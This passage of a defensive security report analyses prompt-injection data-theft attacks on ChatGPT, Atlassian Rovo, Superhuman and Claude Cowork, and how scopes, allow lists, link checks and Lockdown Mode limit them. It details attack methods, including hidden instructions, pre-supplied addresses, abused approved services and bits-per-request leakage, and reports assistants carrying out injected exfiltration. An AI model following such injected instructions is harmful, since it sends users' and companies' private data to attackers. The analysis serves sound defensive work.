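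The final version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but Radware doesn't give the number of tests. Ten successes out of ten would show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 74%, while a hundred out of a hundred would put it above 97%. The figure also describes one email that the researchers had refined against the system, so it doesn't show how often a typical injection works. It still matters because an attacker can refine an email the same way on their own account before sending it to a victim.

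Radware noticed that OpenAI's restrictions on opening addresses did not behave the same way each time. Such a restriction is weak against an agent that can try again. If it blocked 80% of attempts, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A fixed rule in ordinary code would block repeated attempts as reliably as the first. ChatGPT had a separate check on image addresses, but Radware found no comparable check on the pages ChatGPT's agent opened.

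Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies, and supplied a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware made it public on 18 September in an advisory also titled *ShadowLeak* (2025).

Radware advises companies to strip hidden text from emails before an assistant reads them. This would have removed the instructions in its demonstration, but an attacker can write instructions in visible text, as Aim Labs did in EchoLeak. Radware prefers software that monitors an agent's actions and checks them against the user's request, and it was recruiting customers to test such a product. The software would need access to the agent's tool calls. By Radware's own argument, a customer can't observe these calls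 from its own network, so the provider would have to supply them.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI's first fix stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so an attacker could no longer make it add stolen text to one. On 26 September 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way around the fix. The attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance, and the ones ChatGPT opened revealed the data.

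Radware (2026) announced this attack on 8 January under the name ZombieAgent. It could also spread by email, because ChatGPT could send addresses from the victim's mailbox to the attacker, whose server could then send the malicious message to them.

OpenAI's second repair, in December, restricted links that come from emails. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, ChatGPT now opens such a link only if it appears in a well-known public index or the user provided it directly. The first repair had controlled whether ChatGPT could change an address, but not who had written the address.

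### How Rovo sent out tickets and documents

Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks as tickets, and Confluence, where companies keep internal documents. It is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide to organising a Jira backlog and asks Rovo to organise theirs. The guide contains hidden instructions that make Rovo search Jira and Confluence, then send tickets and documents to the attacker's server using its URL retrieval tool, which opens web pages. Rovo does this without asking for approval.

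The user's task gave Rovo a good reason to read many tickets, so only the outgoing web request was out of place. The chat shows the suggestions for the tickets but not that request, so a company that became suspicious a week later would find no evidence of the leak there.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, which The Hacker News considers a loose use of the term. The term is accurate only in that sending the data required no separate approval.

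Besides uploaded files, PromptArmor lists support tickets, web pages and connected services as possible ways to deliver the attack. It says the attacker could take anything Rovo can reach through its connectors, but the demonstration covered only Jira and Confluence.

PromptArmor traces the leak to the retrieval tool, which did not check whether Rovo had composed the web address itself. Rovo also displays images from its answers, which could give data a second way out, but PromptArmor did not demonstrate a complete attack that way.

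### What the web search setting switched off

The attack still worked after the organisation's administrator disabled web search. According to PromptArmor, the setting removed Rovo's ability to search but left the tool that opens search results.

Web search looks like a single feature to users, but the software uses at least two tools for it, one that sends a query to a search engine and another that fetches a page from a given address. The setting removed the search tool, which an attacker doesn't need because they already know the address of their own server.

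Atlassian's early 2026 post *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents* promised that if an administrator disabled web search, agents would "stay strictly internal". The post was about the custom agents that customers build, but Atlassian's training page *Administer Rovo* says that one administrative decision applies consistently across Rovo's search, chat and agents. An administrator who had read both would reasonably have concluded that disabling web search kept company data inside the company.

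The design error was to treat the name of a feature as a limit on a capability, meaning something the software is able to do. Let $T$ be the set of tools that remain after an administrator has changed a setting, $D(t)$ the destinations that tool $t$ can contact, and $A$ the destinations an attacker can read. No data can reach the attacker through these tools only if

$$\left(\bigcup_{t \in T} D(t)\right) \cap A = \varnothing$$

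Disabling search made $T$ smaller, but the retrieval tool remained and could still contact the attacker's server. A setting protects against theft only if it covers every tool that can contact an attacker's server.

This mistake is easy to make because designers usually treat the web as a source of information. In Rovo's agent settings, web search appears under "Knowledge". AWS's *Admin controls* describes a similar switch for Amazon's Quick Research product and says that with web search off, the product uses only internal data sources. No one has reported a flaw in that product. But the description covers only what the product reads, and a customer who wants to prevent leaks needs to know which requests it can still send. The edit setting in ChatGPT for Google Sheets had the same weakness.

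### Whether Atlassian has fixed the flaw

PromptArmor reported its findings to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on 4 June and 29 July. On 5 August, 74 days after its first report, it published the findings and described Rovo as still vulnerable. PromptArmor says Atlassian had thanked it but sent nothing further.

The Hacker News found no update by 8 August, and no one has publicly confirmed a fix since. The flaw may have stayed open for months, or Atlassian may have fixed it without an announcement, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak. Only PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, has reported that the attack worked with web search off. This doesn't make the finding doubtful, but independent confirmation would be useful.

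Atlassian did fix another Rovo flaw, in which a link could open Rovo's chat with an attacker's instructions already filled in. Rovo then carried them out in the account of whoever clicked, much as Copilot did in SearchLeak. The researcher loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* dates the report to 4 November 2025 and the fix to 8 July 2026. Atlassian paid a $6,000 reward.

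Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that the data could leave through Rovo's research agent, which can visit a series of websites without the user's involvement. The whole theft could happen in one run of the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* adds that the audit trail resembled ordinary research, so even a company that reviewed Rovo's logs might have missed the theft.

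Atlassian's fix stopped such links from running an attacker's instructions. PromptArmor delivered its instructions in a file instead, and it still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the fix.

Atlassian's current instructions for administrators, *Manage web access for Rovo*, list two separate switches. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. An administrator can turn search off and leave access on, but not the reverse. PromptArmor had found this distinction missing. The page is undated and doesn't mention PromptArmor, so it is not evidence that Atlassian split the setting in response or fixed the retrieval tool.

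The web search and web access switches are both on by default, so an administrator who turned off web search before the web access switch existed should check whether web access is still on. Turning off web access addresses the danger better than turning off web search alone, but it does not cover every way data can leave. Atlassian warns that with web access off, "a connected tool may not be blocked".

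### How to test whether a channel is closed

Some administrators start checking an assistant's access limits by asking the assistant what it can access. In *How are we validating Rovo Agent data boundaries before production rollout?*, the Atlassian user Prashanth (2026) describes restricting an agent to certain projects and then asking it which projects it could access. The agent listed the correct ones, but Prashanth treated this only as a first check and asked other users for better methods.

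An assistant's description of its own tools can be useful to an attacker, who needs only one lead that works. Radware and Varonis both asked the assistants about their tools before testing what they found. The description is much less useful to a defender, because the model may leave out a tool that it could still use if instructed to.

A better test is to check whether the request reaches its destination. The administrator can set up a web server that the company controls, openly ask the assistant to visit a page on it, and look for the request in the server's log. The page's address can include a harmless made-up word to show that text gets through. The test needs no hidden instructions because it measures what the tool can do, not whether someone can trick the model. It doesn't need real data either, since Atlassian offers customers separate test sites, described in *Now try Rovo on Sandboxes!*,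 that can be kept free of their working data.

The administrator should first run the test with the setting on. If no request arrives, the test may be faulty, and an empty log with the setting off wouldn't show that turning it off stops the requests. The server's log also shows which computer sent the request, so the administrator can tell whether the provider's servers opened a page or the employee's browser loaded an image. The company's own network logs can't replace this log, because they wouldn't record a request sent by the provider.

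If even one request reaches the test server with the setting off, the channel is open. If none arrives, the channel may still be open, because the model may have declined to open the page. If the model would open the page one time in ten, twenty attempts would still have a 12% chance of producing no request. The assistant may also refuse an unfamiliar test server but accept a well-known host where an attacker can open an account, as ChatGPT's image check did.

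The test has to cover every place where people use the assistant and every tool that can contact outside systems, including research agents, image display and connectors. Varonis recommends repeating such tests periodically, which makes sense because the provider can add a tool at any time. But no number of failed attempts is as good as a statement from the provider that its software refuses every outgoing request from the assistant when the setting is off. The customer can then test that specific promise.

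### What an administrator can switch off

Until Atlassian confirms a fix, customers can turn off web access or block Rovo for some apps. However, Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access* explains that a company with several Jira apps on one site keeps Rovo's chat and AI-powered search as long as any of those apps has Rovo enabled. An administrator who blocks Rovo only in the app with the sensitive tickets would therefore leave the chat running.

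Varonis warns that organisations may be unable to remove the danger because they can't uninstall Rovo. Atlassian confirms that Rovo's apps can't be removed but says administrators can deactivate their AI features. Doing this for every app should remove the assistant used in these attacks but leave ordinary search available.

Varonis advises companies to disconnect services they don't use and to keep legal, personnel, finance and security-incident files out of Rovo's reach. An attacker who finds a way to get data out through Rovo can then take only the data it can still access.

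## Permission scopes that limit which files an assistant can reach

Permission scopes set in advance which files an assistant can open. An attacker who gets past every other defence can still take only those files. Google's and Microsoft's servers enforce the scopes with ordinary code, so hidden text that manipulates the model cannot widen them.

### Google's scopes for spreadsheets

Google has several scopes for reaching a user's spreadsheets, and they differ mainly in how many files they cover.

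- `spreadsheets` lets a program read and change every spreadsheet in the user's Google Drive. The consent screen, as LiveFlow, a maker of spreadsheet automation, reproduces it, says "See, edit, create and delete all your Google Sheets spreadsheets".
- `spreadsheets.readonly` covers the same files but allows no changes.
- `drive.file` covers individual files of any type that the user picks in a Google window, plus those the program creates. According to Awesome Table's *Authorization scopes*, a help page for another add-on, the consent screen describes these as "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app".
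- `spreadsheets.currentonly` covers the spreadsheet in which the add-on is running.

Picking a file under `drive.file` resembles the remedy Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. The user's choice both identifies the file and gives the program authority to open it, and text in a supplier's report can't substitute for that choice. Under Hardy's remedy, though, the compiler would receive a new reference for each job, whereas a program keeps its access to a picked file until someone withdraws it.

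Add-ons also need permissions unrelated to files. One lets them display web content in sidebars and pop-ups, which PromptArmor's fake ChatGPT sidebar also needed. Another lets a script contact outside servers. Wisesheets, which makes financial add-ons, lists this permission in its *Disclaimer* as "Connect to an external service".

### How an add-on ends up with its scopes

A developer can list the scopes in the add-on's manifest, a configuration file. If they don't, Apps Script infers them from the function calls in the code. Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons* warns that this can give the add-on far more access than it uses, up to full control of a user's Gmail account. Developers of published add-ons must replace that Gmail scope with a narrower one, and some sensitive scopes require Google to verify the developer's program first.

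A developer whose add-on works only on the open file can add a one-line comment, `@OnlyCurrentDoc`, which tells Apps Script to limit the scope to that file. Poehnelt, who used to work on Google Workspace, writes in *Currentonly Scopes in Google Apps Script* that without the comment, Apps Script may request access to all of the user's spreadsheets, even if the code touches only the open one.

Some developers request broad access because Google leaves them no narrower option. Poehnelt explains that the narrow scope works only with Apps Script's basic built-in functions. An add-on that needs the more advanced Sheets interface, perhaps for complex formatting, has to request access to every spreadsheet even if it uses only one.

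Scanning can also only examine code that exists when the developer prepares the add-on, so it misses any script that an AI model later writes or loads from an attacker. Such a script can use any permission the user has already granted, including ones the developer's own code uses for a single minor feature.

In January 2025 Google began showing people who run scripts from the Apps Script editor a consent screen with a separate choice for each permission. They could now let a script use their spreadsheets but not their mail, where previously they had to accept or refuse the whole request. But users can choose only among the scopes the developer has requested, so they can't narrow a request for all their spreadsheets to just a few of them.

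### One hidden instruction in an account with 5,400 files

Suppose Alice's Google account holds 400 spreadsheets and 5,000 other files, all of which she can edit. She has picked six files for her assistant, and she has one spreadsheet open when the assistant reads a hidden instruction to collect everything it can.

| Permission the assistant holds | Files it can read | Existing files it can change |
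|---|---:|---:|
| The whole Drive, read-only | 5,400 | 0 |
| All spreadsheets | 400 | 400 |
| All spreadsheets, read-only | 400 | 0 |
| Files Alice picks | 6 | 6 |
| The open spreadsheet only | 1 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and an actual theft could be smaller if the assistant failed to find a file or the outbound channel carried little text. The number for picked files grows with use. If Alice picks three new files a week and never withdraws access, the assistant can open more than 150 after a year.

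Read-only access doesn't reduce the number of files an attacker can steal, but it can remove one way of sending them out. An assistant that can't change a spreadsheet can't insert a formula like the one in CellShock. It could still send data out by putting it in an image address or opening a web page.

A narrow scope also gives an attacker fewer places to put instructions. An assistant that searches Alice's whole Drive may read a document that a stranger shared with her. One that can read only the open spreadsheet will never read that document, so the attacker has to get text into the spreadsheet or another source the assistant uses.

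The table makes the narrowest scope look safer than it is, because the one file the assistant can still reach is usually the spreadsheet the user is working on, which may be the most sensitive one they have. This scope would have allowed both the CellShock and the Ramp thefts.

### The listing says one thing and the demonstration another

ChatGPT for Google Sheets appears to use this narrow scope. Its Google Workspace Marketplace listings of 22 April and 31 May 2026 show the same four permissions: to manage spreadsheets "that this application has been installed in", display third-party web content, see the user's email address and see their personal information. Yet PromptArmor, which first reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May, between the two listings, showed a script taking twelve workbooks with the permissions the user had granted to the add-on.

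Google's documentation makes these two facts hard to reconcile. The consent text it lists for the scope that covers only the current document has the same wording, with "documents" in place of "spreadsheets". According to the documentation, the narrow Sheets permission does not extend to other spreadsheets in the user's Drive. Poehnelt writes that a script under this scope gets an error if it tries to open another file by its identifier or web address. Yet PromptArmor's script got from one workbook to eleven others.

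*Transfer data from one spreadsheet to anotherone* (Guille, 2023) describes a script that could open a second spreadsheet when its consent screen mentioned all spreadsheets. When the screen mentioned only spreadsheets where the application was installed, the same call failed, and the error message listed the broad scope as the missing permission.

The listing also doesn't include permission to connect to an external service, although the stolen data reached PromptArmor's server. Poehnelt says a script needs this permission to make outside requests. The add-on has permission to display outside web pages, and a web page can send data, but PromptArmor doesn't say whether its script sent the data that way.

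A change to the listing probably doesn't explain the conflict, since the permissions were the same before and after the report. PromptArmor doesn't name any scopes or show a consent screen. OpenAI didn't mention the add-on's scopes in its public reply on Hacker News, and its help page doesn't state which spreadsheets the add-on can reach. Either company could probably settle the conflict by publishing the list of scopes the add-on held during the test.

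Until then, an administrator shouldn't take the listing as proof that the add-on is confined to one workbook. OpenAI's fix removed script-writing, but the listing's permissions did not change. A later copy of the Google Workspace Marketplace page, from when the add-on had about 3.5 million installations, still shows the same four permissions.

### Microsoft 365 grants by site, folder and file

Microsoft Graph has both narrow and broad file permissions. In Microsoft's examples of delegated access, `Files.Read` lets a program read files in the user's own OneDrive, and `Files.Read.All` extends this to files that others have shared with the user. `Sites.Read.All` covers the SharePoint sites the user can open.

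Microsoft also has a family of "Selected" permissions, which give a program no access at first. Microsoft says access requires three steps. An administrator approves the permission in Entra, Microsoft's identity management service. Someone with sufficient rights then assigns the program a role, such as read or write, on a particular site, list, folder or file. Finally, the program presents a token that includes the permission. With `Files.Read.All`, by contrast, the program has access as soon as an administrator approves the permission.

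A grant on a folder covers every file inside it (Office 365 for IT Pros, *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files*, 2026). Under delegated access, the user's own rights still apply. If an assistant has a grant on a folder of twelve files and Alice can open nine of them, the assistant can read those nine for her. It can't read the other three, or any files outside the folder that Alice can open.

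Granting access to individual files or folders would suit an assistant that handles one team's invoices, but it does not scale easily. Each grant stops the item from inheriting permissions from the level above, and SharePoint limits the number of such exceptions. Someone also has to make a new grant whenever the work moves to other files or folders.

Live access through ChatGPT's SharePoint connector requires both `Sites.Read.All` and `Files.Read.All`, and the connector doesn't support `Sites.Selected` for live search, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*. This may be partly due to Microsoft. In a comment on a developer blog post by Microsoft (2024), Michal Kubis reported that Graph's search function did not work with `Sites.Selected` alone, and that it searched everywhere once `Sites.Read.All` was added.

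OpenAI lets administrators list the SharePoint sites ChatGPT may use, and OpenAI's software enforces the list. That should stop an injected instruction from making ChatGPT open a file on an excluded site, because the check doesn't depend on the model. But the token OpenAI holds is still valid for every site the user can open. If someone stole the token, or OpenAI's check had a bug, Microsoft's servers would not enforce the shorter list.

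Microsoft's consent screen also offers less choice than Google's granular one. An administrator can deselect optional permissions in ChatGPT's settings beforehand, but must accept or cancel the whole request in Entra. Administrators can still prevent employees from granting consent themselves. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Stop Microsoft 365 Users Uploading SharePoint Online and OneDrive* (2025) notes that where employees can consent, the first one to connect ChatGPT to OneDrive registers it with permission to read items in all site collections. It recommends turning user consent off or limiting it to low-impact programs.

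### Keeping sites and labelled files from Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot has broad access by design, so Microsoft lets administrators limit what it can find. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an allow list of sites for Copilot and organisation-wide search. The list can hold up to 100 sites, according to Microsoft's announcement, but Copilot can still use the employee's emails, chats, calendar and OneDrive files, as well as files they have viewed or received from colleagues. An attack like EchoLeak, which arrived by email, could therefore still use Copilot to search the employee's mailbox.

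Administrators can also hide individual sites. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that this setting leaves permissions unchanged, so employees can still open the files, and Copilot can still summarise one that is open in Word. The setting doesn't work on OneDrive. On a site with more than 500,000 items, it can take over a week to take full effect, which is too slow for an emergency.

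The setting originally made an exception for files the employee had used recently. These may be the files an attacker wants, since people use the files that matter to their current work. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove the exception later that month, along with the Copilot buttons on hidden sites.

Companies can also mark individual files with sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", and some labels encrypt the file. But a label alone doesn't hide a file's name and other details, so confidential files can still turn up in Copilot searches (Redmond, 2025, *Why Copilot Access to "Restricted" Passwords Isn't as Big an Issue*). Redmond recommends hiding the site or using a data loss prevention policy, which blocks Copilot from using files with a given label.

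Such a rule may not restrict other companies' assistants. In Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, testers gave four assistants links to SharePoint files and asked for summaries. These are some of the results from 18 May 2026.

| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
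| Encrypted by its label, but the user may open it | Read it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it |
| Encrypted and open in Excel, with extraction forbidden | Blocked | Summarised it | No add-on access | Summarised it |
| On a hidden site, not recently used | Not found by search | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Microsoft competes with the other three companies and used the results to recommend Copilot. It doesn't report how often it repeated each test. The policy in the first row was written to block Copilot, so that row is weaker evidence against the other assistants than it appears. Still, the result matters to companies that rely on such a policy, because connecting a second assistant can bypass it.

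The ChatGPT and Claude connectors failed to decrypt a file that the user was allowed to open, although the Claude connector decrypted a preview of the content in another test, where a policy blocked Copilot. The ChatGPT and Claude add-ons for Excel could summarise an encrypted workbook once the user had opened it, because they worked on the copy that Excel had already unlocked. The Excel result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to protect files with narrow scopes.

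### ChatGPT's controls for Google Drive

In Enterprise workspaces that have the feature, administrators can restrict what ChatGPT reaches in Google Drive. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says administrators can allow or block whole shared drives, which belong to a team, and separately decide whether ChatGPT may use My Drive, an employee's own storage. They can't exclude a folder, a single file or files with a particular Drive label, but in SharePoint they can exclude files by sensitivity label.

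The restrictions apply to searches, reading and writing, according to OpenAI's data controls page. If $U$ is the set of files the user can open, $S$ the files the approved scopes cover and $A$ the files the administrator allows, then ChatGPT can reach

$$U \cap S \cap A$$

Suppose 300 of Alice's 5,400 files are in a shared drive for finance. Blocking that drive leaves 5,100 files that ChatGPT can still reach. If Alice keeps a copy of the budget in My Drive, ChatGPT can find the copy. If a salary file sits in a general drive with 2,000 harmless documents, the administrator has to block all 2,001, move the salary file or accept the risk. Blocking by drive therefore works best for companies that already keep sensitive files in separate drives.

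Administrators can also disable particular actions, such as updating a document. These unified Drive actions are off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces but on in ChatGPT Business. Disabling an action in ChatGPT doesn't withdraw a scope that Google has already granted, so the company's Google administrator must withdraw it separately. OpenAI notes that the two administrators may be different people. Each might assume that the other has removed the access.

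### The case for broad access

People often want an assistant because they don't know where a file is. One of OpenAI's example requests for the Drive connector is to find the latest project plan and summarise the next steps. An assistant limited to files the user picks can't do this, because the user would have to find the plan first. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites from Copilot can make its answers inaccurate or incomplete. An incomplete answer can do harm too, for example if a manager approves a contract without learning that a newer version exists.

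Even simple spreadsheet work can need a second file. Yeo (2025), in *Apps Script*, wanted a script to read a sales record and create invoices in a separate template, but got an error requiring access to all spreadsheets. Tight limits can also increase risk, because an employee whose approved assistant can't open the budget may upload it to a personal AI account, where the company has no controls. Redmond considers employees uploading files to ChatGPT a bigger problem than what Copilot can reach.

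These are good arguments for letting a search assistant read widely, but not for giving the same access to an add-on that formats tables, or for leaving that access on while the assistant summarises a stranger's document. A company could use one assistant for searching and another with narrower access for working on imported data.

A single product could also separate finding a file from reading it. Microsoft's paper recommends that connectors return only details such as file names where those are enough, and release more only after the user acts. Alice could search all 5,400 names and then pick the two files she wants the assistant to read. For requests that need the text of only one or two documents, this would keep most of the convenience and expose far less. However, a question such as "what did we decide about pricing?" may need the text of many files, and even file names can reveal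 a merger or a dismissal.

### What a consent screen leaves out

A consent screen shows the program and the data it may use. When Alice allows an assistant to see all her spreadsheets, she is deciding whether she trusts its developer. The screen doesn't show that a supplier, a job applicant or anyone else whose text the assistant reads may be able to control how it uses that access. She can't assess these people in advance, because many will send her something only after she has agreed.

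The descriptions also cover each permission separately. "See all your Google Sheets spreadsheets" sounds harmless for a tool that analyses spreadsheets, as does connecting to an external service for a tool that fetches share prices. Together, these permissions let a manipulated assistant read a budget and send it to a stranger. A more useful screen would explain what the permissions allow in combination and warn that text in one file may influence what the assistant does with other files.

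## Output controls that limit where an assistant can send data

Even an assistant with the narrowest scope can read the open spreadsheet, which may be the file an attacker wants. Once the assistant has read a file, output controls restrict the requests it can make and the images and links it can display, to keep the data from leaving even if the assistant follows an injected instruction.

*The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, an analysis of the Copilot leaks on the security blog trackr.live, recommends putting the main defence on outgoing data, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, while an assistant has only a few ways to contact the outside, which its developer can list. An exercise at Anthropic supports this approach. In February 2026, one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, its programming assistant.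 The prompt looked like routine setup steps, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Filters that look for suspicious text in documents could not catch the instruction, because the user had entered it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the attack.

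### Why an approved site can still receive stolen data

The simplest output control is an allow list of destinations. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of injection attacks on assistants that hold a secret, found that an allow list blocked every attack, however the model encoded the data. The list also blocked legitimate requests to sites that weren't on it.

That result follows from the design, since a request to an unlisted server is never sent. But it holds only if the attacker cannot read data that reaches a listed server. Microsoft's list failed to meet this condition because it included services that forwarded requests. Two cases from January 2026 violated it more directly, because the approved service itself accepted data from anyone.

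The first was the email program Superhuman, whose content security policy allowed the Google site that hosts forms. In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the user asks for a summary of recent mail, and an unopened email makes the assistant submit other messages to the attacker's form through an image, as in the Codex leak. One answer leaked the full text of several sensitive emails, and an answer in another test leaked parts of more than 40.

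PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, deployed a first patch on Tuesday and finished the repairs on 11 January, a day before publication. Removing the Google site from the list would not have been enough, because Superhuman Mail's assistant could also open any web address, and a sister product, Superhuman Go, displayed images from any site.

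The second case was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can contact very few outside addresses. It must be able to reach Anthropic's own programming interface, which includes a service for uploading files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a document whose hidden text contained the attacker's key to that interface. Claude used the key to upload the victim's loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Cowork didn't ask for approval.

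Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's code environment in 2025. Anthropic first closed his report, then confirmed on 30 October that such leaks were in scope, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. The flaw was still there when Cowork launched. Anthropic then promised to update the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

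In a later account, Anthropic said it had thought of the list of approved sites as a filter on destinations. It now calls each entry a "capability grant", because approving a site permits everything that site can do. Approving the interface had therefore allowed uploads to any customer's account.

The fix checks which account a request belongs to. All traffic to Anthropic must pass through a proxy program, which now accepts only requests with the token issued to that Cowork session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

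Superhuman could not have copied this fix because a Google form has no token that ties it to the victim. An email program that checks only the site can't distinguish a colleague's survey from an attacker's form. Superhuman would have to stop loading such images or check the whole address.

### OpenAI's check on exact addresses

OpenAI chose to judge the whole web address instead of relying on a list of well-known sites, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and strict lists produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through them.

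OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically loads a page or image, it checks whether the exact address is in the crawler's index. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the address is missing, ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, which the user can open or copy.

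OpenAI says the software checks whether a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the information to the user for confirmation or blocks the request. The protection covers searches and page visits in Deep Research and page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Radware had found no comparable check in Deep Research in 2025.

This control is most inconvenient for addresses that are new, private or made to order. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car and is offered a link to a car search for London. Including the user's city makes the link useful but also discloses something about them. ChatGPT also requests confirmation for every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. People who often use such sites will see many warnings about harmless links and may get into the habit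 of dismissing them, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

Anthropic uses a different test for Claude's page-reading tool. The tool may open only an exact address that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned, as Willison (2026) explains. This stops Claude from adding stolen text to an attacker's address. Previously, the tool could also follow links inside pages it had already opened, including links an attacker had written on their own page. Ayush Paul's attack used this exception. Willison reports that Anthropic has since removed it.

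### How much a choice between fixed addresses can reveal

Exact matching still allows a small leak. An attacker can publish several pages, wait for the crawler to index them and then learn something from which page the assistant opens. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper on the link check.

If the attacker has $k$ pages, each request selects one of $k$ possibilities and so carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. After $R$ requests, the attacker has at most

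$$R \log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

An address the assistant can compose freely carries much more data per request. An address of 1,000 characters can hold a good-sized paragraph. If each character is one of 64 possibilities, the address carries $1{,}000 \times \log_2 64 = 6{,}000$ bits. With 1,024 fixed pages, a request carries only 10 bits, so sending the same amount takes 600 requests. Doubling the number of pages adds just one bit per request, so an attacker gains little speed by publishing more.

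The rule therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets. Leaking a 128-bit cryptographic key would take 13 requests with the same 1,024 pages. A single request could reveal whether a company plans to sell a division.

A rate limit caps $R$. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that could send only 10 characters per prompt, because ChatGPT at the time opened no more than 10 addresses for each. The attack was slow enough for a user to notice and stop. In the example above, that limit would spread the paragraph over 60 prompts and the key over two. If the assistant could compose addresses freely, the same limit would let through ten paragraphs in one prompt, so a rate limit is of little use without exact matching. The limit also needs to count requests over at least a whole conversation, or the attacker can continue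 at the next prompt.

Rehberger suggests preventing the assistant from requesting the same address twice in a session, or storing the first response so that repeat requests never reach the attacker's server. This helps more when the attacker has fewer pages. With 32 pages that can each be opened only once, the order of the visits reveals fewer than 120 bits, just short of the key. With 1,024 pages, the rule offers little protection because the attacker needs only 13 of them to get the key. Rehberger had not tested whether ChatGPT already limits repeat requests in this way.

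### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode for people who can't accept even a slow data leak. The setting launched for enterprise and similar plans in February 2026 and was extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI recommends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026).

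In this mode, ChatGPT reads web pages only from copies OpenAI has already stored. The attacker's server never receives a request, however many pages the attacker has published. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so an injected instruction can't override it.

Lockdown Mode greatly limits what ChatGPT can do. Search results may be out of date or missing. Deep Research is unavailable, as is agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT may not show images from the web and can't download files for analysis, and code it writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network. Users can still upload files and generate images, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

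Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes to them, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so the administrator has to choose which apps to allow. OpenAI advises against any action in an untrusted app, and against write actions in trusted apps if an outsider might see the result. Replying to a customer's support ticket is one such write action. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, but the data could still be sent out by another route.

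Lockdown Mode has no effect on Codex's network access. An employee could switch it on in ChatGPT and then sort email with Codex, where PromptArmor demonstrated a leak in April. The mode also does not stop injected text from influencing an answer. On personal accounts, where the user can turn the mode off for a single chat, a manipulated answer could give them a plausible reason to do so.

### Permission levels for connected apps

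ChatGPT's app permissions determine when it needs the user's approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a Malay edition of its page for administrators, listed the levels as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". OpenAI now calls them "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions".

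The third level is the hardest to assess. ChatGPT approves low-risk actions itself, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or fail. OpenAI gives examples of actions that can need more review, such as sending an email, editing a file or sharing health information, but no complete list. A user can also enter this level without intending to, since one button on an approval card accepts both the current action and all later low-risk actions through the same account.

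The "Allow all actions" setting removes the confirmation prompts. OpenAI leaves it out of the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus, though it may be available for a single app. OpenAI says in its June whitepaper that ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions, which is hard to reconcile with this setting. Administrators should go by the setting rather than the whitepaper.

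These levels govern calls to connected apps, so they don't cover images in answers or pages opened on the web. On the July page, OpenAI separately promised "locked-down network access" for conversations that use apps, to keep data between OpenAI and the connected tools. The security section of the current English page doesn't include that promise. On another current help page, OpenAI says only that some connected sources restrict external web access.

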